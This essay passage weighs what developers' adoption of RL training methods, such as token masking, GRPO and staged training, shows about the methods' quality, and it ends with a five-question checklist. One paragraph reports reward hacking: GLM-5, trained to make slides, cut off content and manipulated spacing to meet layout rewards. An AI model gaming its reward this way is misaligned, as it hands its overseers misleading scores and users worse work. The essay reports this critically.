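Developers mostly report how capable their models are. The main results table for Kimi K2.5 has 51 rows on subjects such as mathematics, programming, web search and video, and none of them measures safety. The row that comes closest to measuring honesty is SimpleQA Verified, but it tests whether the model knows facts, not whether it tells the truth about what it knows or has done. The CyberGym row tests how well the model finds security flaws in software, so a higher score could mean a more dangerous model.

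Developers do work on safety. Moonshot included a safety evaluation for Kimi K2 and trained a judge model to detect unsupported factual claims. Nvidia's RL tasks for Nemotron 3 Super included resisting attempts to bypass safeguards and avoiding unnecessary refusals. But developers usually justify a new loss or training stage with capability scores. If a method raised those scores and also made a model slightly more willing to mislead users, it would look like an improvement in the published comparison.

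Z.ai found a minor case of reward hacking when it trained GLM-5 to make slides. The reward depended partly on measurements of the finished layout, and the model learned to satisfy them by cutting off content that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Z.ai noticed and closed the loopholes, but a rising layout score alone would not have revealed the problem. Widespread adoption of a method is therefore weak evidence of whether it makes models more honest or better aligned.

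### Do large investments make adoption stronger evidence?

Developers have good reason to choose methods carefully, because a bad one can ruin a large and expensive training run. They also run tests that they never publish. Adoption is therefore good evidence that a method is workable. If developers adopt 60% of better methods and 5% of harmful ones, adoption raises the probability that a method is better rather than harmful from 50% to 92%.

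Knowing that a developer had a lot to lose doesn't help much in choosing between two workable methods. Moonshot and Z.ai both had a lot to lose, and they chose opposite temperature schedules. High stakes can also make developers cautious, so they may keep a familiar method even when an unfamiliar one is better. Timbers praises Microsoft's cautious recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 because he has often seen recipes collapse when teams changed too much at once.

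The argument is stronger when a developer keeps a method through several generations of models while changing much else, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. By then the developer has had several chances to replace the method and has seen it work under different conditions.

### A checklist for two claims

Five questions help in judging what a developer's choice shows:

1. What exactly did the developer adopt or drop, and at which stage?
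2. What did it compare the method with, and on what size of model?
3. What else changed, and did the developer have another reason for the choice?
4. Did other developers reach the same result independently?
5. Which outcomes did anyone measure?

Several developers have adopted token masking as a remedy for mismatched generation and training programs, which suggests that it is workable but doesn't show that it is the best remedy. Z.ai used IcePop for GLM-5, and Nvidia used the same strategy during Nemotron 3 Ultra's distillation. Moonshot used a related method for K2.5 and cited IcePop as similar work, so the three choices are not fully independent. Masking is also convenient, since a developer can save the necessary probabilities as the model generates its answers. Moonshot calls its version essential for stable training on long tool-use tasks, but doesn't show a run without it. None of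 the three developers describes comparing masking with 32-bit output layers or with DeepSeek's practice of replaying expert choices.

Nvidia's reports don't support the second claim, that training in successive RL stages failed, even though Nvidia dropped the approach after Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia had given Super's software training its own stage because attempts at software tasks were slow and needed long contexts. For Ultra, it ran RL on all tasks together and then merged specialist models by on-policy distillation. By its own account, it added the specialists because training on more and more tasks at once left too little training for each, not because Super's stages had worked badly.

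Developers also kept training in stages. Ultra's software teacher went through SFT, PivotRL and then full RL. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in successive RL stages, and Nvidia used RLHF and several stages of full RL for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Nvidia had found a way to train more skills in parallel, which is a good reason to change a recipe even if the old one worked.
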